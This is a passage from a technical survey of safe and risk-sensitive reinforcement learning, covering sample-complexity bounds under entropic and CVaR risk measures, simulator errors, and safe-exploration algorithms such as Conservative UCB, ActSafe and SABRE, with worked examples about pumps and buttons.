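| 10 | 270 | 74,000 | 1,000 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 5.5 billion | 125,000 |
| 100 | 2.2 million | 4.9 × 10¹⁴ | 1 million |

The exponential growth comes from events that can change the entropic value substantially even when they are too rare to observe. For example, when β = 1 and an action normally leads to a total of 10, a failure that yields 0 with probability e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000, lowers the entropic value from 10 to 9.3. The same failure lowers the expected value by less than 0.001.

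A failure with probability e^(−βh) changes the value by about 0.7/β. To estimate the value to within ε, the learner has to know this probability to within a relative error of about βε, which requires observing around 1/(βε)² failures. Each failure takes e^(βh) draws to observe on average, so the lower bound is around e^(βh)/(βε)² draws.

The exponent depends only on the product of β and h, so an operator can avoid the exponential growth by reducing β in inverse proportion to the horizon. However, the measure then penalizes a loss of fixed size less as the horizon grows. The bounds also hold for negative β, which describes a risk-seeking learner, for which rare successes rather than rare failures dominate the value.

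### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk averages over the worst fraction τ of outcomes. For the pump on setting 3 with τ = 0.1, the worst tenth of outcomes is made up of the 6 percent of steps in which the pump fails and another 4 percent in which it survives. Failure therefore counts as if it had a probability of 60 percent instead of 6, and the pump's recursive value drops from 6.49 to 1.56.

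An error in the estimated failure probability grows by the same factor of 1/τ, so if a failure lowers utility by h, the learner has to know its probability to within ετ/h. The exact probability matters only when it is below τ, because above that, failures make up the whole worst fraction and a few more or fewer do not change the average. Below τ, each draw has variance at most about τ, so the learner needs on the order of h²/(ε²τ) draws. Estimating a probability near one half to the same precision would take on the order of h²/(ε²τ²) draws.

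Mortensen and Talebi nevertheless claim a lower bound of order SA·h²/(ε²τ²) for learning a policy. The proof in their May 2026 preprint uses a failure probability of about (1−τ)/2 and a lemma that requires it to be at most τ. Both conditions hold only if τ is at least 1/3, where 1/τ and 1/τ² differ by at most a factor of 3. For τ = 0.05, the failure probability would be 47.5 percent, and the average of the worst 5 percent would be 0 in all the problems the learner must distinguish. The construction still works with a smaller failure probability, but the resulting bound scales only with 1/τ, not 1/τ².

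Mortensen and Talebi compare their result with bounds that Deng, Khan and Zou published in 2025, under which SA·h⁴(1−γτ)/(ε²τ) draws are necessary and SA·h⁴/(ε²τ²) are sufficient. For γ = 0.9, τ = 0.05 and ε = 1, these bounds are 191,000 and 4 million draws per state and action. Even if the claimed rate of 1/τ² holds, it gives only 40,000 here, because it grows more slowly with the horizon. It would exceed the older lower bound only for τ below about 1/h², which is 1 percent in this example. It is therefore still open whether learning requires 1/τ² draws.

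### Risks that no number of samples can rule out

The worst-case measure ignores how likely an outcome is. An action that always leads to a total of 10 has a worst-case value of 10, but any chance of getting 0 lowers that value to 0. A learner that has seen n good outcomes and no bad ones cannot distinguish a chance of zero from a chance far below 1/n. As with free waiting in shortest-path problems, however many samples the learner draws, there is some problem in which it is likely to be wrong.

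Mortensen and Talebi prove that this happens for every utility function that assigns minus infinity to losses beyond some size, unless the measure reduces to the expected value. Their proof uses the argument about clean runs from the start of this section, with a probability of failure that shrinks towards zero. The result applies when the effective horizon is long enough for such losses to occur. Their upper bound shows that a finite number of draws is enough if u is finite everywhere. Together, the two results determine which of these measures a learner can optimize from samples.

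The excluded functions include ordinary ones, such as the logarithmic utility log(1+t), which is common in economics and is minus infinity for a loss of 1 or more. A rule that forbids any chance, however small, of losing more than a given amount also has the effect of setting the utility of such losses to minus infinity.

An operator who wants such a rule needs information that does not come from sampling. For example, if a machine's design guarantees that every possible outcome of an action has a probability of at least 0.001, about 3,000 draws of the action without a particular disaster are again enough to rule out that disaster as its immediate result, with 95 percent confidence.

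## When the simulator differs from the real system

Suppose the operator's pump simulator is correct for settings 2 and 3 but wrong for setting 1, where the simulated pump keeps running with probability 0.95 per step and the real one with probability 0.92. With 100 draws per setting, the learner's estimates are noisy enough that it still picks setting 3, the best setting on the real pump, in about a third of its runs. With 10,000 draws per setting, it picks setting 1 in about 999 runs out of 1,000 and loses 0.68 in value on the real pump. Extra draws bring the estimates closer to the simulator's probabilities, so here they make the learner more likely to pick the wrong setting.

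### How a small error grows over the horizon

Feng and colleagues bound the effect of such faults with a single number β. For every state and action, the real and simulated probabilities of the next states differ by at most β when the absolute differences are added up, and the utilities also differ by at most β. Let D be the largest difference between a policy's real and simulated action values. One step contributes an error of at most β in the utility and γβ/(1−γ) from wrong next states, since a state's value can be as large as 1/(1−γ). The error from all later steps is at most γD. Therefore

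D ≤ β + γβ/(1−γ) + γD, and hence D ≤ β/(1−γ)².

The simulator's best policy can then fall short of the real system's best policy by up to twice this amount when used in the real system, because the simulator may overestimate the value of its own best policy and underestimate the value of the real one.

The pump's value is just as sensitive to its survival probability, so the square of the horizon is not an artefact of the proof. If that probability equals γ, an error of 0.001 in it changes the value by about 0.025 at γ = 0.9 and by about 2.5 at γ = 0.99.

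### The accuracy that the planning theorem requires

The planning theorem of Berdoz and Wattenhofer states how good the simulator has to be. Let d be the largest KL divergence, over all states and actions, between the real distribution of the next state and the simulated one. Their planner for a whole society comes with a guarantee if

d < ε²(1−γ)⁶/(8ΔU²).

(Another theorem in the paper shows a fourth power of 1−γ, but it uses the range of the total welfare in place of ΔU, so the condition is the same.)

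The sixth power is the square of three factors of the horizon:

1. By Pinsker's inequality, which relates KL divergence to differences in probability, a wrong distribution shifts an average by at most √(2d) times the range of what it averages. The next utility and the value of everything after it have a combined range of ΔU/(1−γ).
2. This error recurs at every step of the plan, which adds a second factor of 1/(1−γ).
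3. The planner acts on the wrong estimates at every decision, which adds a third factor and a 2.

The total loss from the simulator's inaccuracy is then at most √(8d)·ΔU/(1−γ)³, and it has to stay below ε. Berdoz and Wattenhofer call these error terms "non-controllable" because adding draws, deepening the tree or adding raters does not reduce them.

The next table shows the limit on d for ΔU = 1 and a tolerance of a tenth of the largest possible value. The third column gives the equivalent error in the probability of an event that happens half the time. The last column gives how many real observations of one action with two possible outcomes it typically takes for the estimated distribution to reach the limit.

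| γ and ε | Limit on the KL divergence | Largest error in a probability of 0.5 | Real observations per state and action |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5, ε = 0.2 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.006 | 6,400 |
| γ = 0.9, ε = 1 | 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00025 | 4 million |
| γ = 0.99, ε = 10 | 1.25 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.0000025 | 40 billion |

An operator with four million real observations of each pump setting could compare the settings directly and would not need a simulator. Nobody could collect such data for a society, because the condition covers every possible state, including those that have never occurred. Berdoz and Wattenhofer concede that the accuracy can be measured exactly only if the true dynamics are known, and suggest using a conservative estimate.

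A simulator that barely meets the condition leaves no room for sampling error. If its inaccuracy takes up half of the allowed error ε, the planner needs as many samples as it would with a perfect simulator and an allowed error of ε/2.

This accuracy, like the sample sizes in the same theorem, is sufficient but may not be necessary. For the pump with ε = 1, only setting 2 is unacceptable. Even if every survival probability in the simulator were wrong by almost 0.02, setting 3 would still rank above setting 2, so the learner would return an acceptable setting. Such errors correspond to a KL divergence of about 0.0025, 20,000 times the theorem's limit.

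The general condition can also be relaxed. Feng and colleagues compare the value of each policy in the two systems directly, so their bound grows only with the square of the horizon. Combined with Pinsker's inequality, it implies that a policy that is nearly optimal in the simulator loses at most a further √(8d)·ΔU/(1−γ)² in reality. A divergence below ε²(1−γ)⁴/(8ΔU²) keeps this extra loss below ε. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, that threshold is 1.25 × 10⁻⁵. The survival problems behind the cubic bound limit how much further the condition can be relaxed. In those problems, the good and ordinary actions differ by a KL divergence of order ε²(1−γ)³, so a simulator with errors of that size could swap them.

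KL divergence can also exaggerate small differences between the simulator and the real system. If the simulator gives zero probability to an event that really happens once in a billion steps, the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply, although an event that rare hardly changes any value at γ = 0.9. The sum of absolute differences that Feng and colleagues use stays small in this case.

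### Restricting a policy that nobody can inspect

Berdoz and Wattenhofer doubt that anyone can build a model of society accurate enough for their planner to govern. They propose instead using the planner's estimates to veto the actions of another policy, which can be a black box, such as one built on a large language model. The restricted policy is then safe in their sense: for any given state, with probability at least 1 − δ, the best continuation after every action it might take is worth at least ω on average.

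Since the continuation is discounted by γ, an action is safe if its value is at least γω plus its immediate utility. The immediate utility is uncertain, so the rule assumes the highest possible one, U_max, and adds an allowance α for errors in the estimated value. It permits an action only if

estimated value ≥ γω + U_max + α.

Five sources of error contribute to α. In the formulas, L stands for √log(12(CA)^(H−1)/δ). The social utility is the average over N people, n of whom rate the simulated states.

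- **The simulator's inaccuracy:** 2ΔU·√min(d/2, 1−e^(−d))/(1−γ)²
- **Asking only some of the people:** L·ΔU·√(1/n − 1/N)/(1−γ)
- **The K draws for the immediate utility:** L·ΔU/((1−γ)·√(2K))
- **The C draws for the value of what follows:** γ·L·ΔU/((1−γ)²·√(2C))
- **Stopping the tree at depth H:** γ^H·ΔU/(1−γ)

The theorem holds for any simulator and any number of draws, raters and layers. But when the simulator is poor or these numbers are poorly chosen, α is so large that no action passes.

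Take the pump with ω = 5. All three settings are safe, with average continuations worth 5.84 to 6.10. Before the allowance, the threshold is 0.9 × 5 + 1 = 5.5, and the settings' action values are 6.38, 6.26 and 6.49. The following table assumes that the estimated values happen to be exact and that only the simulator's inaccuracy contributes to α. (It counts each step's utility from the state at the start of the step. Berdoz and Wattenhofer use the state at the end, which would make the threshold harder to clear.)

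| Bound on the KL divergence | Allowance α | Permitted settings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.45 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| 0.00003 | 0.77 | 1 and 3 |
| 0.00004 | 0.89 | 3 |
| 0.00005 | 1.00 | None |

The last row corresponds to an error of about 0.0024 in the survival probability of setting 3. This requirement is looser than 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ but still strict for a model of a society.

Sampling errors have the same effect. With a perfect simulator, δ = 0.05, a tree of 44 layers and a million draws for each of K and C, α is 1.9 and no setting passes. With ten million draws, α falls to 0.71 and all three settings pass. If only 1,000 people out of ten million rated the states, α would rise by another 8.6. Even with unlimited draws, the tree needs 24 layers before setting 3 passes, because a shallower tree leaves out too much of the future. The veto therefore removes much of the need for accuracy, but planning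 still takes many draws when there are too many states to list.

After the rule removes some actions, the restricted policy must rescale the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Equation 10 in the paper divides them by 1 − Π(s), where Π(s) is the total probability that the original policy gives to the permitted actions, but it should divide by Π(s). Suppose the original policy chooses settings 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and the rule removes setting 2. Then Π(s) is 0.8, and the correct new probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75. The printed formula gives 1 and 3. The conference version of Berdoz and Wattenhofer's paper contains the same error. The error does not affect the safety theorem, which depends only on which actions keep a positive probability.

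A more serious problem arises when no action passes and the policy stops. Berdoz and Wattenhofer write that, with high probability, society is then not in a destructive state, one from which no policy can achieve ω. Their definition does not ensure this, because it constrains only an average over possible next states. An action that leads to a continuation worth 10 half the time and to ruin the other half meets a requirement of ω = 5. If ruin follows, the policy stops in a destructive state. Stopping also has consequences, because somebody or something else has to make the next decision.

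### Correcting the simulator with real samples

An operator who can also sample the real system may use the simulator to reduce the number of real samples. Feng and colleagues analyse this for a learner that knows the simulator's probabilities exactly, knows β, and can observe the real outcome of any action in any state. Their algorithm first computes the action gaps in the simulator. It discards every action whose gap is at least

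2β/(1−γ)² − ε(1−γ)/2,

because a model error of size β could not make such an action the only good choice in reality. It then learns from real samples with the remaining actions only. The sufficient number of real samples is of the order

N·log(1/δ)/((1−γ)³ε²),

up to logarithmic factors, where N is the number of remaining actions, added up over all states that offer a choice. If a system has 50 actions per state and the simulator rules out 45 of them everywhere, the learner needs a tenth as many real samples.

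If only one action per state remains, the learner needs no real samples. For the pump with ε = 0.5, this requires a simulator whose survival probabilities are all within about 0.00035 of the real ones. At an error of 0.0005, the algorithm can discard setting 2 but has to compare the other two on real pumps. The rule is stricter than this pump requires because it has to work for every problem. Any errors below 0.01 would leave setting 3 in first place.

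Feng and colleagues use breakable machines to prove a lower bound of the same form, except that N counts only the actions whose simulated gap is below a second, smaller threshold. The bound applies to learners that must succeed on every real system within β of the simulator. The two thresholds differ by at most a constant factor unless β is small, and both select the same actions if there is a wide gap in the simulator between the good actions and the rest. The bound requires δ below 1/40 and a tolerance ε that is small compared with the effect of the model error.

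The simulator can therefore reduce the number of actions to test, but not the number of real samples that each remaining action needs. A simulator whose survival probabilities may be wrong by 0.01 cannot help decide between two actions that differ by 0.001. Feng and colleagues observed this in a sailing problem with β = 0.3. A learner that started from the simulator's action values did better at first, but to reach high rewards it needed as many samples as a learner without a simulator.

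Limiting how many errors a simulator has, but not how large they are, does not help by itself. Feng and colleagues cite a 2018 result by Jiang that a simulator can be useless even if it is wrong about only one action in one state. In the tree with one hidden reward, for example, the simulator might match the real tree except that it shows a dead end where the reward is. A learner that doesn't know which leaf is wrong has to test the real leaves one by one, as it would without a simulator.

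### Policies that tolerate a range of errors

If no real samples are available, the operator can look for a policy that does as well as possible under the worst dynamics within some distance σ of the simulator. In *The Curious Price of Distributional Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2023) study how many simulator calls are needed to find a policy whose worst-case value is within ε of the best achievable. Their learner estimates the simulator's probabilities in the usual way and then plans for the worst case, where the distribution of the next state can change separately for each state and action.

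The answer depends on how the operator measures distance. Under total variation, which is half the sum of absolute differences, the necessary and sufficient numbers match up to logarithmic factors. For small enough ε, both are of the order

SA/((1−γ)²ε²) × min(1/(1−γ), 1/σ).

This is never more than the rate for ordinary learning. Under the χ² divergence, which divides each squared difference by the simulated probability, the number of draws needed can be far larger. The table gives the number of draws per state and action for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, leaving out constants and logarithms.

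| Range of dynamics | Necessary | Sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| The simulator only | 1 million | 1 million |
| Total variation, σ = 0.1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Total variation, σ = 0.5 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| χ² divergence, σ = 1 | 6 million | 200 million |
| χ² divergence, σ = 100 | 100 | 10 billion |

Total variation makes learning easier because it shortens the effective horizon. At every step, the opponent can send the system to the worst state with probability σ, whatever the policy does. If G is the difference between the best and worst states' values, then G ≤ 1 + γ(1−σ)G, which limits G to about 1/σ, compared with 1/(1−γ) in ordinary learning. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, G is at most about 2 instead of 100.

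Shi and colleagues conclude that robustness comes "almost for free". That holds for a fixed tolerance ε, but a tolerance of 1 is half the spread of values in robust learning with σ = 0.5 and only a hundredth of the spread in ordinary learning. If the tolerance is instead a tenth of the spread in each case, the formulas give 500,000 draws for robust learning and 10,000 for ordinary learning.

Under the χ² divergence, the opponent can make rare events much more likely. With σ = 1, it can raise a probability of 0.0001 to about 0.01, but it cannot raise a probability of 0. The learner therefore has to find out whether a failure can happen and how rare it is, much as it does for a risk measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. For large σ, the two bounds still differ greatly.

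Robustness protects the operator from getting less value than predicted, but it does not correct the simulator's errors. In the opening example, a total variation of σ = 0.03 is just enough to cover the simulator's error on setting 1. The worst-case survival probability is then 0.92 for setting 1 and 0.91 for setting 3. The robust learner still picks setting 1 and guarantees a value of 5.81. The real pump achieves this value, but the operator loses 0.68 compared with setting 3.

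### Using the simulator to learn how to explore

Feng and colleagues assume that the learner can choose its starting state. When it can't, real samples are harder to collect. Even if a simulator is too inaccurate to find the best policy, the learner may still be able to use it to learn how to reach the states where it needs data. Wagenmaker, Huang and colleagues (2024) study this use in *Overcoming the Sim-to-Real Gap*.

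Suppose a robot has to make 20 correct left-or-right moves to reach two buttons. The first button works with probability 0.6 and the second with probability 0.5, but the simulator swaps these probabilities. A policy copied from the simulator always presses the worse button. A robot that moves at random reaches the buttons in only about one run in a million. If the robot copies only the route from the simulator and presses the buttons at random, about 270 real runs are enough to identify the better one with 95 percent confidence. Even if each move failed with probability 0.1, the robot would reach the buttons in 12 percent of runs and would need about 2,200 runs in total.

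Wagenmaker and colleagues prove a general version for runs of H steps from a fixed starting state. They assume that the real and simulated next-state distributions differ by at most ε_sim in total variation, though the learner need not be given ε_sim. Both systems must be low-rank, meaning their transition probabilities are linear in a limited number of features. The learner is given the simulator's features but not the real ones. Some policy must reach every direction of the feature space in the simulator. The learner also needs a class of value functions rich enough to represent the results of its planning steps in both systems.

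In this setting, they compare three ways for a learner to use simple tools, namely least-squares regression and random variation of its actions:

- Without a simulator, the learner cannot learn efficiently, because random variation rarely leads to informative states.
- Copying the simulator's best policy cannot efficiently reach an error much smaller than the order of ε_sim.
- Copying a set of exploratory policies from the simulator, adding random actions, and then fitting a policy to the real data takes a polynomial number of real samples, even for errors far below ε_sim. This is an exponential improvement over the other two.

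The comparison with learning from scratch applies only to these simple tools. More elaborate algorithms can explore low-rank systems efficiently without a simulator, but most rely on computations that are often unavailable in practice. Wagenmaker and colleagues also cite 2021 lower bounds by Malik and colleagues showing that efficient transfer is impossible in general. Those bounds do not cover low-rank systems, so the assumption about features is essential.

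This result is compatible with the lower bound of Feng and colleagues, because the robot in the example still has to press the real buttons often enough to tell 0.6 from 0.5. The simulator only eliminates the runs in which the robot would not have reached the buttons.

Wagenmaker and colleagues tested the idea on a real Franka robot arm pushing a puck. Their method succeeded in all six trials, while the policy copied directly from the simulator failed in all six. If the two methods were equally good, all six successes would come from their method only about once in 924 times, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But the trials covered one task on one arm, and a failed push does little damage. Exploratory policies deliberately visit a wide range of states, and the number of real samples doesn't measure how dangerous those states are.

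## Exploring a real system without causing harm

In the survival problems behind the cubic bound, with γ = 0.9, a learner needs about 4,480 draws of each ordinary action to come within 0.06 of the best value. About 448 of those draws end in permanent failure. These failures are harmless in a simulator, but with real pumps the learner would wreck about 448 of them for every setting it rules out. Acting in the real system does not reduce the number of draws needed, because the lower bound covers that case too.

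In safe exploration, the learner may not take an action until it has reason to believe the action is safe, but it usually has to take the action to get that reason. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) call this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in *Conservative Bandits*.

### Two buttons and no prior knowledge

Suppose a machine has two buttons. In one version, button A earns 1 per press and button B destroys the machine. In the other version, the buttons are swapped. A learner that cannot tell the versions apart presses A first with some probability q. Its first press destroys the second version with probability q and the first version with probability 1−q, and at least one of these probabilities is a half or more.

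Knowing that A is harmless helps the operator only a little. Suppose A earns 0.5 per press on every machine, while B earns 1 per press on a good machine and destroys a bad one at the first press. Until the learner presses B, it sees the same thing on both machines, so the probability that it ever presses B is the same on both. If it may destroy the bad machine with probability at most δ = 0.05, it presses B on the good machine with probability at most 0.05. With γ = 0.9, the best policy for the good machine is worth 10, and this learner earns at most 0.95 × 5 + 0.05 × 10 = 5.25 on average. More time or a better algorithm doesn't help, because the evidence about B is the number of presses times the evidence per press, and the safety requirement keeps the number of presses close to zero.

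Theorists who prove guarantees for safe exploration therefore assume some knowledge that does not come from trial and error:

- A known safe action or policy gives the learner somewhere to start and something to fall back on. If harm is limited and the learner can make up for it, the slack in the safe policy also pays for some trials.
- Smoothness means that similar actions have similar effects, so that trying one action gives information about its neighbours.
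- A labelling oracle tells the learner whether an action is safe without the learner having to take it.
- A person to ask can demonstrate a safe action in a situation that the learner does not recognize.

With the two buttons, a safe fallback prevents disaster but makes half of the reward unattainable. One correct label for B would solve the problem completely.

### Paying for trials out of safe earnings

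The simplest case is a bandit in which the worst outcome of a trial is a loss of money. Wu and colleagues imagine a company that wants to test new versions of its website but cannot afford to lose more than 10 percent of its revenue at any time. The current version is the default action, which earns μ₀ per round on average, and the new versions are the K alternatives. At every time t, the learner's total expected reward must be at least (1−α)μ₀t, where α is the share of revenue the company can afford to lose.

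Each round with the default action then adds αμ₀ to a budget. With μ₀ = 0.5 and α = 0.1, that is 0.05 per round. A round with an alternative that yields zero reward uses 0.45, so nine default rounds are needed for each such trial.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, proceeds as follows in each round:

1. Compute a range of plausible values for the average reward of every action.
2. Pick the action whose range has the highest upper end. This is the usual UCB rule for bandits.
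3. Compute the budget that would remain after taking this action if every action were only worth the lower end of its range.
4. Take the action if this pessimistic budget is not negative. Otherwise take the default action.

Wu and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward that the learner loses compared with always taking the best action. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the regret of Conservative UCB after n rounds is at most of the order

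√(Kn) + K/(αμ₀).

The first term is the regret of an ordinary bandit algorithm, and the second is the regret added by the constraint. With K = 10, α = 0.1, μ₀ = 0.5 and a million rounds, the two terms are about 3,200 and 200. A simpler method, which takes only the default action until it has built up enough reward above the required minimum to learn without restriction, has a regret of order √(Kn)/(αμ₀), or about 63,000.

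Wu and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can avoid the second term. A rough calculation shows where it comes from. Suppose each alternative is worse than the default by Δ, except that one might be better by Δ. To rule this out, the learner needs on the order of 1/Δ² draws of each alternative at a loss of Δ per draw, which adds up to K/Δ. The constraint allows a total loss of αμ₀n. If Δ is about K/(αμ₀n), testing every alternative would use up the whole allowance, so the learner may have to leave a better action undiscovered. Missing that action for n rounds means a loss of nΔ = K/(αμ₀).

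The regret added by the constraint grows quickly as the company becomes more cautious. With α = 0.001, the second term is 20,000, and the constraint, rather than the learning problem, determines the regret. The lower bound holds even if the learner knows μ₀ exactly and only has to meet the revenue target in the last round.

A learner that may sometimes miss its revenue target faces a similar limit. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) compares two problems that differ by only 1/√T, too little to distinguish them reliably in T rounds. A choice that loses reward in one problem is correct in the other, where the alternative violates the constraint. So in at least one of the two problems, regret and violation together are of order √T on average. The relevant gaps are non-zero in both problems, so the argument does not rely on an exact tie between actions.

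In all of these problems, a good round can make up for a bad one. That is a reasonable way to model revenue, but if pressing button B destroys the machine, earnings from button A can't restore it.

### A baseline policy with room to spare

The same idea carries over to problems with many states. *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL* (Huang, Yang and Liang, 2022) considers a learner that explores in episodes of H steps. Every policy it runs must have an expected total cost of at most τ, and it starts with a baseline policy whose expected cost is at least κ below that limit. The learner explores without seeing rewards, then must find a good policy for whatever reward function the operator supplies.

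The learner runs the baseline until it can predict the baseline's cost accurately. It then considers every policy whose estimated cost plus a margin for error stays within the limit, and runs the one whose outcome is most uncertain. It stops exploring once none of these policies is very uncertain. The uncertainty measure is concave, meaning that the uncertainty of a mixture of two policies is at least the weighted average of their individual uncertainties. Once exploration stops, the learner can therefore also bound its error for policies it was not allowed to run.

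Rewards and costs are on a scale where each total is at most 1. Let ζ be the safety margin of the safest policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on δ, the sufficient number of episodes is of the order HS²A/ε² without a constraint and

(HS²A/ζ²)·(1/ε² + 1/κ²)

with safe exploration. The next table gives both for 100 states, 10 actions, 10 steps and ε = 0.1.

| Requirement during exploration | Episodes, without constants |
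|---|---|
| None | 10⁸ |
| Expected cost within the limit, ζ = 0.5 and κ = 0.1 | 8 × 10⁸ |
| Expected cost within the limit, ζ = 0.1 and κ = 0.05 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |

The title's claim of "nearly no additional" samples is therefore fair when the margins are wide, but not when they are narrow. If the finished policy must also meet a new cost limit with a margin of m, the term 1/ε² becomes 1/(ε²m²). All these sample counts are sufficient, so they do not show how many extra samples safety requires.

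The "zero constraint violation" in the guarantee refers only to each policy's expected cost, so a single run can still exceed the limit. Huang and colleagues' algorithm for low-rank systems uses part of the slack κ for completely random actions, which it takes with probability κ/6 at each of two steps in a run. An operator who cannot accept an occasional random action needs a limit on every step.

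### Inferring safety from similar actions

Smoothness lets the learner approach a limit gradually. Suppose a dial sets the pressure in a tank. The pressure is 0.3 at setting 0 and must never exceed 0.5. The learner knows that the pressure rises in a straight line as the dial turns, by at most 1 per unit, so settings up to 0.2 are certainly safe. The pressure actually rises by only 0.2 per unit, so all settings up to 1 are safe, but the learner has to find this out from readings with a typical error of 0.1.

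The learner takes 16 readings at the highest setting it knows is safe, updates its estimate of the slope, and moves up to the highest setting that is safe even if the slope is two standard errors steeper than the estimate. The table assumes that the estimates are exact.

| Readings so far | Highest setting the learner can use |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 0.44 |
| 32 | 0.66 |
| 48 | 0.77 |
| 160 | 0.91 |

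If the learner took all its readings at setting 0.2, it would need about 2,300 to reach 0.91. Each move to a higher setting makes the next readings more informative, because the slope has a larger effect there. The method depends entirely on the pressure following a straight line. If a valve jammed at setting 0.4 and the pressure jumped, the learner could not predict it from the readings below 0.4.

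*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (Shi, Liang and Shroff, 2023) extends this reasoning to problems with many steps, each with a safety limit. An action can be harmless now but lead to a state from which every continuation breaks the limit, like a car entering a bend too fast. The algorithm therefore works backwards from the last step. It permits an action only if, for every possible next state, the estimated danger plus an allowance for error stays within the limit and the algorithm has already found that state to be safe.

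The guarantee requires a good deal of prior knowledge:

- The learner knows a safe way through all the steps, including how dangerous each step on it is.
- The danger of each step and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features.
- The learner knows which next states are possible after each action, though not how likely they are. If it wrongly thought that an action could lead to a crash, it would never try the action, and if it overlooked a possible crash, it could not avoid it.
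- Similar actions have similar rewards and lead to similar futures.
- Between the known safe action and any other, there are intermediate actions, like the positions on the dial.

Under these assumptions, the algorithm keeps every step safe with high probability. After K episodes of H steps, its regret is at most of the order dH³√(dK)/Δ_c, where Δ_c is the slack of the known safe route, reduced by how much the danger can vary between the possible outcomes of one action. The regret of any safe algorithm is at least the larger of

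dH√K/(16√2) and H/(24Δ_c²).

With 20 features, 10 steps and a million episodes, the first expression is about 8,800. The second is 42 for Δ_c = 0.1 and about 17,000 for Δ_c = 0.005. The slack is squared because it takes on the order of 1/Δ_c² noisy readings to tell a safe action from an unsafe one that differs by Δ_c, and each episode used for this can lose up to H in reward.

Shi, Liang and Shroff report that their upper and lower bounds differ by a factor of H²√d, treating the slack as a constant. When the first expression is larger, the factor is H²√d/Δ_c, so it is still unclear how much a narrow slack must worsen performance over a long period of learning.

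### Continuous control

Robots and other physical systems have continuous states, and their behaviour is rarely linear. The ActSafe algorithm (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) therefore assumes that a function from a known smooth family describes the system, apart from random noise. It uses a Gaussian process, a statistical model that attaches an uncertainty to each prediction, to construct a set of plausible versions of the system. The learner must also start with at least one policy that is known to be safe.

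ActSafe works in two stages. In the first, the expansion stage, it runs only policies whose expected cost stays within the limit under every plausible version of the system. Among these, it picks the policy that leads to the most uncertain predictions. As the uncertainty shrinks, more policies meet this cost condition. In the second stage, ActSafe looks for the highest reward among the policies that meet it.

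As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy ActSafe runs has an expected cost within the limit. They also give a number of episodes after which it is nearly optimal. For episodes of T steps and m expansions of the safe set, that number is at least of the order

(m+1)·T⁶/ε²,

with further factors for the size of the system and the flexibility of the model. Doubling the length of an episode multiplies it by 64 or more. This is a sufficient number, and a very cautious one. With T = 100, the factor T⁶ alone is 10¹².

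The near-optimality guarantee covers only policies that the learner can reach by expanding the safe set step by step. If the best policy is safe but differs sharply from every policy the learner can certify, ActSafe will not find it. As in the two-button problem, smoothness gives no information about actions that are too different from the ones already tried.

In simulations of a pendulum and a pole on a cart, As and colleagues ran ActSafe for ten episodes, and it never entered the forbidden region. A version that planned with its best estimate of the system and ignored uncertainty entered the region repeatedly, as did an exploration method with no safety mechanism. ActSafe earned somewhat less reward than either because it was more cautious.

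As and colleagues also built a version for robots that navigate by camera images, with neural networks in place of the Gaussian process. It broke the cost limit far less often than earlier methods, though it earned slightly less reward than the best of them. The proof does not cover this version. A network with random initial weights has no information about the system, so all the methods had a warm-up period of 200,000 steps in which nothing penalized unsafe behaviour. These steps made up less than 5 percent of the data, but they came when the learner had the least information about the system. They suggest that an operator could collect such data in a controlled setting, which would protect the outside world only if the setting were closed off from it.

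### Labels for actions that nobody takes

A labelling oracle lets a learner find out whether an action is safe without taking it. Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022), in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, describe a cleaning robot whose owner can, between runs, look at recorded situations and say whether a given action would have been safe there. The owner answers only yes or no, and only about situations the robot has already been in.

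The learner starts with a set of candidate safety rules, one of which must be correct, and a policy that is always safe, such as standing still. Each label eliminates the candidates that disagree with it. The robot takes an action only if all remaining candidates call it safe. The algorithm, SABRE, rewards the robot for reaching states where the candidates disagree about some action, rather than waiting for such states to come up by chance, and asks for labels there. Once the candidates agree almost everywhere a safe policy can go, SABRE learns the actual task.

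If the assumptions hold, the robot never takes an unsafe action. This is certain rather than just highly probable, because the correct rule always remains among the candidates. The number of labels grows with log(1/ε), since a well-chosen label can eliminate a large share of the remaining candidates. The number of episodes grows with 1/ε² for a system with few states. Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.001 therefore multiplies the labels by about 3 and the episodes by about 10,000, which is a good tradeoff when a person's time is the scarce resource.

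The bound on the number of episodes is much worse. SABRE works with any standard learning algorithm, but it runs that algorithm many times at high accuracy. When the states can be listed individually and SABRE uses one common algorithm, the sufficient number of episodes rises from order H³S³A/ε² to H⁸S⁴A/ε², before a further factor for the complexity of the safety rules. For H = 10 steps and S = 100 states, that is a 10-million-fold increase.

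In practice, SABRE can need far fewer labels. Bennett and colleagues tested it on a small artificial task with four actions and five steps per episode. A greedy learner would go straight to the high rewards, where it learns little about safety, but SABRE first explored a less rewarding path on which the safety rule is easier to learn. After 7,000 episodes, it performed about as well as a standard learner without any safety mechanism. It had requested labels for about 0.2 percent of the states and actions it encountered and had never taken an unsafe action, while the standard learner had taken many.

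The weakness is that the set of candidate rules may not include one that is exactly right. In that case, or if the labels are wrong, the robot may eliminate the rules that would have stopped it and then act with full confidence.

### Asking for help before an irreversible mistake

SABRE's owner answers questions after the fact, but when a single mistake can be final, the learner may want to ask before it acts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies a learner that faces T situations in sequence and in each one either chooses an action or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, which the learner never observes. The chance of avoiding catastrophe in all T situations is the product of these probabilities over the actions taken. The learner's regret is the mentor's chance minus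 its own.

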